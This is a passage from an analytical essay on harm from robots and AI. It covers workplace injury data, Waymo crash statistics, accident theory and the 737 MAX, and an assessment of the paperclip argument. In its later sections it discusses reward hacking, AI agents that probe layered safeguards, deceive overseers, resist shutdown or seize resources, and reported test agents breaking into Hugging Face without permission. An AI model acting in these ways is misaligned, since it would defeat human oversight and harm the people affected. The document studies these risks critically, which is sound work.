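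Usually something else did change. If the plant also cut its workforce to 750, it had 6 injuries per 100 workers both before and after, and the remaining workers are no safer. If similar plants without robots went from 60 injuries to 50 over the same period, perhaps because of a new safety rule, only about 5 of the 15 avoided injuries are due to the robots. The kind of injury also matters, since five amputations could easily be worse than 20 sprains. The technicians the robots injure may not be the people who used to strain their backs, so some workers can be worse off even when the plant as a whole is safer.

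To estimate the net effect, researchers have to compare places or workplaces that have more robots with those that have fewer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compares American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), there were about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. An earlier version of the paper estimated the reduction at 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing firms, and found no effect in sectors that used few robots, which is the pattern one would expect if the robots were responsible.

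The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*, one standard deviation was 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, so each additional robot would have prevented about nine injuries a year. The estimate may be so large partly because the injury records came from high-hazard industries, where robots are concentrated, while the exposure measure was an average for the whole area. The same summary reports no identified effect on the more severe injuries.

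In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers over time and found that a similar increase in exposure reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health. American areas with more robots, by contrast, had more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems. Fear of job loss is a plausible reason. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, cites similar findings on depression and anxiety in China and suggests that better job and retraining opportunities protected some German workers. An employer's injury log would not include any of this, so a fall in recorded injuries is only part of the net effect.

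### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse robots bring shelves of goods to workers. This saves workers a lot of walking and some heavy lifting, but they repeat the same few movements more often.

In 2020 the investigative news outlet Reveal analysed internal records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses and found that injury rates were 50% higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a "serious injury" and said the recovery time it gives workers had inflated the numbers. Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, had told Fortune (2019) that worker safety was the top priority and that engineers considered ergonomics from the start of the design. Reveal reporter Will Evans told Marketplace (2020) that Amazon had spent a lot of money on technological fixes,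 but its efforts did not address the workload.

A later study, *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), partly supports both sides. In records from Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. A severe injury is one that makes the person miss work, such as a broken bone. The non-severe ones are sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties but not absence.

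Much of the apparent conflict with Reveal comes from differing definitions. Reveal counted injuries as "serious" even if they led only to restricted duties, and Burtch and colleagues would call many of those non-severe. Reveal was right that robots came with more injuries of the kind it counted, though Amazon was also right that the definition mattered a great deal.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the original mix. With these percentages, a warehouse that began with 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries would end up with 30 severe and about 88 non-severe, raising the total from 100 to about 118. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries made up more than about a third of the original number. It is unclear whether workers are better off, since a strained shoulder can last longer than a broken wrist.

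Burtch and colleagues attribute the extra injuries at least partly to the faster pace. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that non-severe injuries rose especially sharply in busy periods such as the winter holidays. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by workers. Those in robotic warehouses often found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues in traditional warehouses. If the pace is the problem, Amazon could prevent some of these injuries by lowering its targets while keeping the robots.

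Amazon chose which warehouses got robots, so this evidence comes from comparisons rather than experiments, and those warehouses may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were. The Washington Post found that serious injuries in 2020 were about twice as likely in Amazon's warehouses as in those of other companies, according to *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, a news report republished by the Strategic Organizing Center, a union coalition. That comparison cannot separate the effect of robots from that of Amazon's other practices.

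### Driverless cars

The best evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that this was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

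IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that the variation might partly reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's cars also rarely caused the crashes they were in. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, found that they ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

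Waymo's own more recent figures cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It reports a 95% reduction in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The gross harm includes roughly 180 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, whoever was at fault, but the company estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more over the same distance, which would make the net effect a reduction in harm.

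Waymo adjusts its figure for human drivers' injury crashes upwards because people fail to report about 32% of these crashes to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but the unreported share may differ between cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be about three-quarters. Waymo's data are public, so other researchers can check the calculation.

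Another objection is that average human driving is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. But the effect on net harm depends on what the robotaxi replaces. Compared with replacing an average driver, the gain is larger if the passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk and smaller if they would have taken a bus.

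The results also apply only to certain conditions. The IIHS comparison left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and the researchers cautioned against broad conclusions about all self-driving systems, according to Auto Service World. The cities in Waymo's data have little snow. Even 271 million miles is too few to measure the death rate well, because only a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven in the United States.

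Cheaper and easier travel could also lead people to travel more by car, which Coldicutt and colleagues discuss mainly in connection with emissions. The extra travel would also add crashes, but probably not enough to cancel the safety benefit. If people travelled 50% more miles, all at Waymo's reported crash rate, injury crashes would fall by 73% instead of 82%.

Tesla's evidence is much weaker. In July 2026 its head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have about 1.5 reportable crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have none about one time in five. In November, the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026)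 used federal crash reports to argue, in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were increasing faster than its miles. This is one critic's reading of limited data, but it is another reason not to assume that Waymo's results apply to other companies.

### Machinery, management and machine intelligence

Very little of the harm from fixed robots has anything to do with machine intelligence. Most of the deaths Layne studied appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which would have been just as dangerous with a simple mechanical controller. Most of these deaths required only that the power be on while someone stood within reach of the arm, not the long chain of interacting faults that Perrow described or that brought down two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Better machine perception would have prevented some of them, and so would padlocking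 the power switch in the off position before anyone came within reach.

The warehouse injuries owe more to management. Robots make a faster pace possible, and software can record how well each worker keeps up, but managers decide what pace to demand. In the profiling cases, too, much of the harm depended on what an institution chose to do with a machine's output. The injuries also fit the present-harms account of who gets hurt, since the people at risk are pickers, maintenance workers and agency staff, who have little say in what the company buys.

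The record gives less support to the view that more automation means more physical harm. Waymo's cars depend on machine intelligence far more than a welding arm does, and they seem to be considerably safer than the drivers they replace. But these data cannot be used to test the resource-capture account, because neither account would lead us to expect these machines to seize control of anything. A caged arm has no way to acquire resources, and a robotaxi has a narrow task and little opportunity to do anything else.

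Driverless cars sometimes fail because of their software's decisions, and crash rates can miss these failures. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop signs out. Unlike human drivers, Waymo's cars share their software, so any of them might make the same mistake, and one update can correct them all. Waymo said it had corrected the whole fleet this way by November 17, 2025. A year later the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the fault had not added to the injury figures.

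## Why complex automated systems fail without anyone intending it

Most of the robot deaths had simple causes, but some disasters have no single cause. In these, several parts of a system each fail slightly, or even work exactly as designed, and the combination is deadly. Sociologists and engineers have studied such accidents for decades, mostly in reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and both sides of the dispute about AI now borrow their theories.

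### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979, more than half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces this to four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. The whole core might have melted if someone had not arrived two hours into the accident and seen the problem afresh.

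Perrow concluded that some systems will have accidents like this however hard people try to prevent them. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a problem in the later stage can affect the earlier one. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with one near the end. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, because steps follow quickly in a fixed order and staff cannot pause the process or improvise a substitute. A university is loosely coupled, because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class.

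| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Normal accidents, which Perrow also calls system accidents, happen in the top right cell. "Normal" here means inescapable, not common. Even there, most accidents are preventable and come from the failure of a single component. Automation can change an organisation's place on the chart. Perrow counts welfare agencies as loosely coupled, but Robodebt removed much of the slack by replacing staff checks with thousands of automatic letters a week.

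People usually respond to an accident by adding a safety device, but the device also creates new ways for parts to interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that had been added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) give this example in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and add that backups often share a weakness. One airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because the joint that failed had a second seal.

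Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing these systems. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they also need local control because they are so complex that only the people on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. He thought societies should redesign or scale back the most dangerous systems, and abandon some of them.

### Organisations with few accidents

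Other researchers replied that some organisations are both centralised and decentralised. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and similar operations, which they called high-reliability organisations. A carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The researchers attributed this reliability to constant training, backups, a shared commitment to safety and a habit of learning from near misses.

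Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. The carrier crews, whom the researchers observed in peacetime, could delay flights in bad weather and understood almost every technical aspect of their work. This strong criticism also limits what AI companies can learn from carriers, since nobody fully understands how large learned models produce their outputs. It doesn't apply to letting junior staff stop a dangerous operation, because that policy takes little effort and at worst causes an unnecessary stop.

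### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that Perrow, like most engineers, assumes that something has to fail for an accident to happen. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software had both worked correctly. When the legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines.

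Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. Her method, STAMP, starts from constraints, which are limits on behaviour that keep a system safe. For example, the lander's engines must stay on until it reaches the ground, and a robot arm must not have power while someone is within reach. An analyst then asks what enforces each constraint at every level, from the software up through operators and managers to the regulator. Each controller, human or automated, needs an accurate model of what it controls and feedback to keep that model up to date.

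Losing feedback can be enough to cause a disaster. In Ontario, Canada, private companies took over water testing from a government laboratory, and nobody required them to report contamination to the responsible ministries. When the water supply in Walkerton became contaminated, seven people died and about 2,400 fell ill.

On this view, accidents in complex systems are not inevitable. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling, and they can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Dulac and colleagues call Perrow too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. But Perrow also recommends simpler and looser designs, and differs mainly in being less hopeful that companies will pay for them.

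### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, whose new, larger engines made them less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

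The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the system that moved the tail. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day's crew did not know about it, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

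*The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, an article from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that the aircraft's software did what its specification required. It cites Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause most software-related accidents.

Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. It assumed that they would recognise a fault as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the usual checklist. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, found a second, unwritten assumption, that the fault would look like the one in the checklist. The checklist described movement that "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the tail by a limited amount. If pilots countered it with a switch, MCAS paused for five seconds before starting again. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it did not work on most of the fleet.

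Boeing had evidence that its assumption was wrong. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The company did not share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and the rules did not require it to. The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

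The committee blamed commercial pressure for much of this. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep to its schedule and avoid extra pilot training. An internal email from 2013 records a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function, which would attract less scrutiny. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing at first pointed to the airline's maintenance and the pilots, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). About eight days after the crash, Boeing warned airlines that false sensor data could push the nose down repeatedly, and the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. The aircraft stayed in service until after the second crash.

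Perrow's theory describes what happened in the cockpits well. One bad sensor set off several confusing alarms, and the crews had only minutes to understand them. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, and one investigator said that "The nine factors have to happen together", according to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*. But a very similar crash followed within five months, which would have been very unlikely if the first had required a rare combination of nine factors. The case also doesn't meet Perrow's own definition of a normal accident, which requires that nobody did anything seriously wrong. His remarks on production pressure and on investigators' habit of blaming operators fit the case better than his theory does.

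Leveson's approach explains more. No constraint stopped MCAS from acting on one unconfirmed reading, the pilots had no mental model of the software, and feedback broke down in the maintenance log, the warning system and Boeing's dealings with the FAA. The approach's weakness is that an analyst can describe almost any accident afterwards as a missing constraint. In a thesis that Leveson supervised, Rose found that a related method for analysing hazards in advance would have helped to expose the assumptions about pilots. This finding is encouraging, although Rose already knew which assumptions had been fatal.

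Research on high-reliability organisations highlights the flight the day before the Lion Air crash. The airline could have learned from this near miss if the captain had recorded how the crew saved the aircraft.

MCAS, fixed software that did not learn or plan, played a central part in 346 deaths, more than eight times the number Layne attributed to workplace robots in the United States over 26 years. This supports the present-harms account's claim that modest technology in a critical role can kill many people.

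### Accident theory applied to AI

In 2016 Dario Amodei and other researchers published a list of "concrete problems" in AI safety, such as how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared part of the list with real incidents.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone. Uber had a way for managers to check on operators but rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automation at any moment but relied on it too much to react.

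Raji and Dobbe's medical example is a cancer treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, which cost a Houston hospital $62 million. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system used guidelines and published studies instead. It could not adapt when a breakthrough drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, because only four of the 55 patients in the results that led to the drug's approval had lung cancer. The project ended, and no doctor had trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

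Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators seldom blame a technical malfunction alone, and that safety research should start from real cases. Their conclusion also fits Robodebt and Amazon's warehouses. But Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to illustrate their point, and people could have stopped the system in each one, so these cases are poor evidence about a system that people could not stop.

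*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) turns accident theory into a checklist. Williams and Yampolskiy rate an AI system's coupling and complexity, then ask how soon its output takes effect, how visible its workings are, how often a person checks it and how easily that person could correct it. Rotterdam's risk score would rate fairly well on timing, because an interview came between the score and any penalty. MCAS would rate very poorly, because it acted within seconds and pilots did not know it was there.

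Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. That supports the view that most recorded harm from AI is accidental, although the review is now old and covers few capable agents. They also wrote that the harm AI could do was limited by the power people put directly in its control, but five years later OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face.

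Their checklist also covers reward hacking, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In 2018, an AI that was supposed to master a video game found a bug that let it keep raising its score without continuing to play. As with the Mars lander, no part was broken and the fault lay in what the designers had specified. But the lander had one fixed response to a signal, while the AI found the bug by trying many actions and keeping those that raised its score.

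### The argument for catastrophic risk

Accident theory does not belong to the present-harms side alone. Barrat, in *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?*, cites industrial disasters in an early popular case for the resource-capture account. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues have since made a more careful argument from accidents to catastrophe. It runs roughly as follows:

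1. Skilled organisations have had disasters without malice and without strong competition, as NASA did with Challenger and the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl.
2. People understand AI less well than they understand rockets or reactors, and the industry's safety standards are looser.
3. AI developers should therefore expect serious accidents too.
4. Some of these could be catastrophic, for example if a dangerous model leaked and spread in copies that nobody could recall.

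As evidence that accidental failures happen, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model. The model learned to produce what it should have avoided, and generated hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anyone stopped it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a strong safety culture and several different layers of protection to keep accidents from becoming catastrophes.

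The argument does not require a machine with goals, so someone who finds the paperclip scenario absurd could still accept it. But its examples are weaker than they look. Dulac and colleagues describe NASA as under heavy pressure to launch more often and justify its budget, so Challenger is a poor example of a disaster without outside pressure. Perrow classes both Challenger and Chernobyl as avoidable, which supports the call for a better safety culture but not the claim that accidents are inevitable.

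Perrow also gives a reason to doubt that accidents will lead to catastrophes. The 1984 gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, was the only disaster of its kind among hundreds of pesticide and other plants that were similarly dangerous. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses prevented mass deaths. A catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide. Self-copying software might need fewer, since its spread does not depend on the wind, but Hendrycks and colleagues would have to show this for AI.

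### How far the analogy holds

Perrow's theory is hard to falsify, because a complex, tightly coupled plant that has had no accident may still have one later. Calling accidents inevitable is also of little practical use without saying how often they happen. Suppose a reactor has one chance in 10,000 of a meltdown each year. Over 40 years its risk is about 0.4%, and its owner could reasonably disregard the claim that an accident is inevitable. But 400 such reactors, if their risks are independent, have about an 80% chance of at least one meltdown over the same period. AI resembles the fleet more than the single reactor, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies share their faults.

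A testable version of the theory predicts that, among similar plants, the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more accidents. Perrow cites a study of the petroleum industry that supports this. He also accepts some evidence against the wider fear of cascading failures. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

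A more serious problem with the analogy is that a chemical plant does not search for ways to reach a goal. Suppose a dangerous system has four layers of protection, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose an AI agent can try each layer 50 times, with a one in ten chance of getting through on each attempt, and nobody reacts to its failures. It gets through all four about 98% of the time. Real layers would not behave so neatly, but accident statistics clearly understate the danger from a system that keeps looking for gaps. But accident theory gives no reason to think that an AI would look for gaps.

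One reply is that people in the organisations around a plant do search for cheaper and faster ways to work. Dulac and colleagues argue that people under pressure keep finding them, so safety measures decay in a predictable direction. At Boeing, many separate decisions about MCAS favoured less scrutiny and training. This makes the analogy with AI closer, although managers looking for savings do not usually set out to defeat a safeguard.

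Leveson's approach handles the difficulty better than Perrow's because a constraint can apply regardless of what threatens to break it. If a test computer has no outside connection, neither a stray bug nor a determined agent can use one. But her approach also depends on accurate feedback. The gauges at Three Mile Island misled the operators unintentionally, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI could deceive its overseers, leaving them unable to tell whether it was acting in their interest.

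## The paperclip argument, premise by premise

According to the paperclip argument, a capable enough AI with almost any goal would have reason to get round the people in charge of it, because they could switch it off and they control resources it could use. Accident theory includes no such reason for an AI to look for gaps in its safeguards.

### What the story was meant to illustrate

Bostrom's 2003 paper uses paperclips to make two points. The first is that a machine need not have human motives. Robots in stories often have a slave's wish to rebel, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence could just as easily serve humanity without wanting to revolt, or care only about paperclips. The second is that well-meaning programmers could build the paperclip machine by mistake. Butterick points out in *Domination*, a contrarian essay on AI risk, that leaving something out of a task description is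 a simpler error than creating an evil mind, so it should happen more easily.

Bostrom argued that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not allow that goal to be changed, because a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. In 2003 he found this reassuring, because a friendly superintelligence would protect its friendliness for the same reason.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro extended the reasoning to survival and resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. In a conference talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that such a robot would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.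 In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that a nine-year-old nephew followed the logic easily, while some adults at lectures took it badly and stood up "red in the face".

Bostrom later combined these ideas into one argument, most fully in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It was never a formal proof. According to Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, a philosopher's critique of the argument, the book offers only "the outlines of an argument" that catastrophe is the default outcome. The premises are roughly these:

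1. AI systems can become far more capable than people.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
3. Training may give a system a goal that its makers did not intend.
4. Most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
5. The system could overcome human resistance.

The premises alone show only that a catastrophe could happen. To show that it is likely, someone has to argue that each premise is probable and that the misalignment and ambition would be extreme.

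### Why a limit on the goal may not help

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the problem would remain even if the AI were asked for one million paperclips instead of as many as possible. A reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal", so it can always gain something by counting again.

Suppose an agent cares only about the probability that it has made one million paperclips. When it finishes, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has miscounted or that some clips are faulty. Each check, with any repairs it leads to, removes 90% of the remaining chance of failure. After *n* checks the chance of failure is 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ, and one more check raises the chance of success by 0.009 × 0.1ⁿ. This gain shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. After ten checks the chance of failure is one in a trillion, and an eleventh would still remove 90%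 of it. Stopping adds nothing, so the agent checks again. Once it has used up the easy checks, it could build better instruments, more computers to look for flaws in its own reasoning, and defences around all of this.

The result depends on checks having no downside for the agent. If each check is as bad for the agent as losing a one-in-a-million chance of success, it stops after four, because a fifth would raise its chance of success by only 0.9 in a million. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the same allowance for an agent that wants 32 paperclips, which keeps testing only while no other action is worth more to it. People rarely keep recounting, because they have other things to do. The 2014 book also exempts systems whose goals penalise wide-ranging effects on the world.

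A deadline helps too, because nothing an agent does on Tuesday can change whether it made a million clips by midnight on Monday. Asking for speed is not quite the same. Gallow points out that an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to develop advanced technology. But once the milk has arrived, the agent has the same reason to check as the paperclip machine if it still cares whether it really delivered the milk.

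Even without a deadline or a penalty, an agent would compare ways of checking its clip count. Recounting quietly with the equipment it already has would be better than starting a fight it might lose, because losing would end its checking. The million-clip story therefore works only if the machine can take over easily and safely.

So limiting the number of clips is not enough, but limiting time or effort may be. The remaining difficulty is writing the limit correctly. For instance, a penalty on electricity use would not stop an agent from persuading people to do the counting.

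### The capability record

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not meet Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, because it was good only at chess. The definition covers general wisdom and social skills as well as science.

AI had not reached that point by December 2026, but it had gone far beyond board games. The most striking result came in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had used the same problem in an older version of the paperclip story. He suggested that a machine told to solve it might take over the earth's resources to build more computers, which did not happen.

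The proof is strong evidence of capability, since generations of the best mathematicians had tried and failed. It is only weak evidence against resource capture, because a system that can finish a task with the computers it already has gains little by seizing others. Minsky's machine, by contrast, was short of computing power, so the test would be how a capable agent behaves when it cannot finish its task by permitted means.

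The best-argued doubts concern the speed and breadth of progress. *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, disputed Bostrom's idea that a system could redesign itself into a superintelligence within days. Modern models come from huge operations that gather data, test designs and build computing clusters. Meta credited about 170 people with Llama 2 and 736 with its Llama 3.1 models, even though it was using AI for more of the work. The article accepted that AI agents might soon write 95% of the code for their successors, but predicted no sudden jump, because AI would be doing most of the work long before it did all of it.

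This is a reasonable objection to a leap that takes days, but a weak one to the premise, which sets no date. A gradual rise would give people more time to notice trouble, but that matters more to whether they could resist than to this premise. Progress could also speed up once AI took over the last human contributions, if those turned out to be the bottleneck.

Other parts of the article are now out of date. It said that AI systems could not make long-term plans, because ChatGPT started afresh with every conversation. It also said there was no reason to give a scientific chatbot the power to hack into someone else's data centre. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test agents were working towards goals for days at a time, and they broke into Hugging Face even though nobody had given them permission.

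Whether AI will be superhuman across a broad range of tasks is harder to settle. Mathematics suits AI training because a computer can check a proof, while someone trying to run a factory or win a war gets slow and ambiguous feedback. AI could remain superhuman at tasks like mathematics and mediocre at tasks like running a factory. But hacking also gives quick, clear feedback, since an attempt either gets in or fails, and a system would not need every human skill to be dangerous.

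### Intelligence and good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In geometry, "orthogonal" describes lines at right angles. Here it means that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. There are minor exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

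Philosophers who believe in objective moral truths may reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and act on them. Bostrom avoids this objection by defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We can call this man irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to move all his pain to Tuesdays. A machine could likewise be good at achieving its goals even if it took no account of morality.

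The psychologist Steven Pinker is often listed among the opponents of the paperclip argument. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, Pinker asks why intelligent robots would want to take over the world, and blames the idea on "alpha-male psychology". But he also writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. If Bostrom's machine takes over, it does so because that would help it make paperclips, not because it has any desire to dominate.

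A better objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. Gallow observes that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up with that task as its goal than with one picked at random from all conceivable goals. Bostrom also concedes in a footnote that the thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The thesis is true, but it shows only that intelligence alone cannot be relied on to make a machine good, and it leaves open which goals real training will produce.

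### What training produces

Developers cannot write down everything they value, so they reward a system for a proxy objective, a measurable target that usually correlates with what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects examples of how this can fail. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Agents can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent was trained to open chests with keys, but when placed in surroundings full of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

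Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that failures like these will continue and that developers will miss some of them. But the paperclip argument also depends on how severe the failures are. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The argument requires a system that values people so little, or something else so much, that it would accept the permanent loss of human control. Thorstad argues that no known example comes close, and that many of the known examples involve very simple programs.

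Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The conversation is poor evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from its behaviour during a long task. Understanding an instruction is also different from being motivated to follow it. *Superintelligence 12* gives the standard reply, using the example of an AI that paralyses people's faces into grins after they ask it to make them smile. The AI would know what they had meant, but its goal would be to produce smiles.

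Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, give a deeper reason for optimism. A language model first learns to imitate human text, so it picks up roughly human goals along with human ways of reasoning. Language models became excellent reasoners without appearing to maximise anything, whereas the classic argument implies that better reasoners should be more single-minded. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model consuming the world to count some paperclips again.

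However, they also explain how this could change. Since about 2024, developers have added a second stage of training that rewards a model for working through long problems to correct answers, usually in subjects such as mathematics where software can check them. The reward depends on the result, not on whether a person would have reached it the same way. DeepMind used a similar method for AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and other board games, and found strategies that people considered alien. The more of a model's ability comes from the second stage, the less its human-like beginnings can guarantee.

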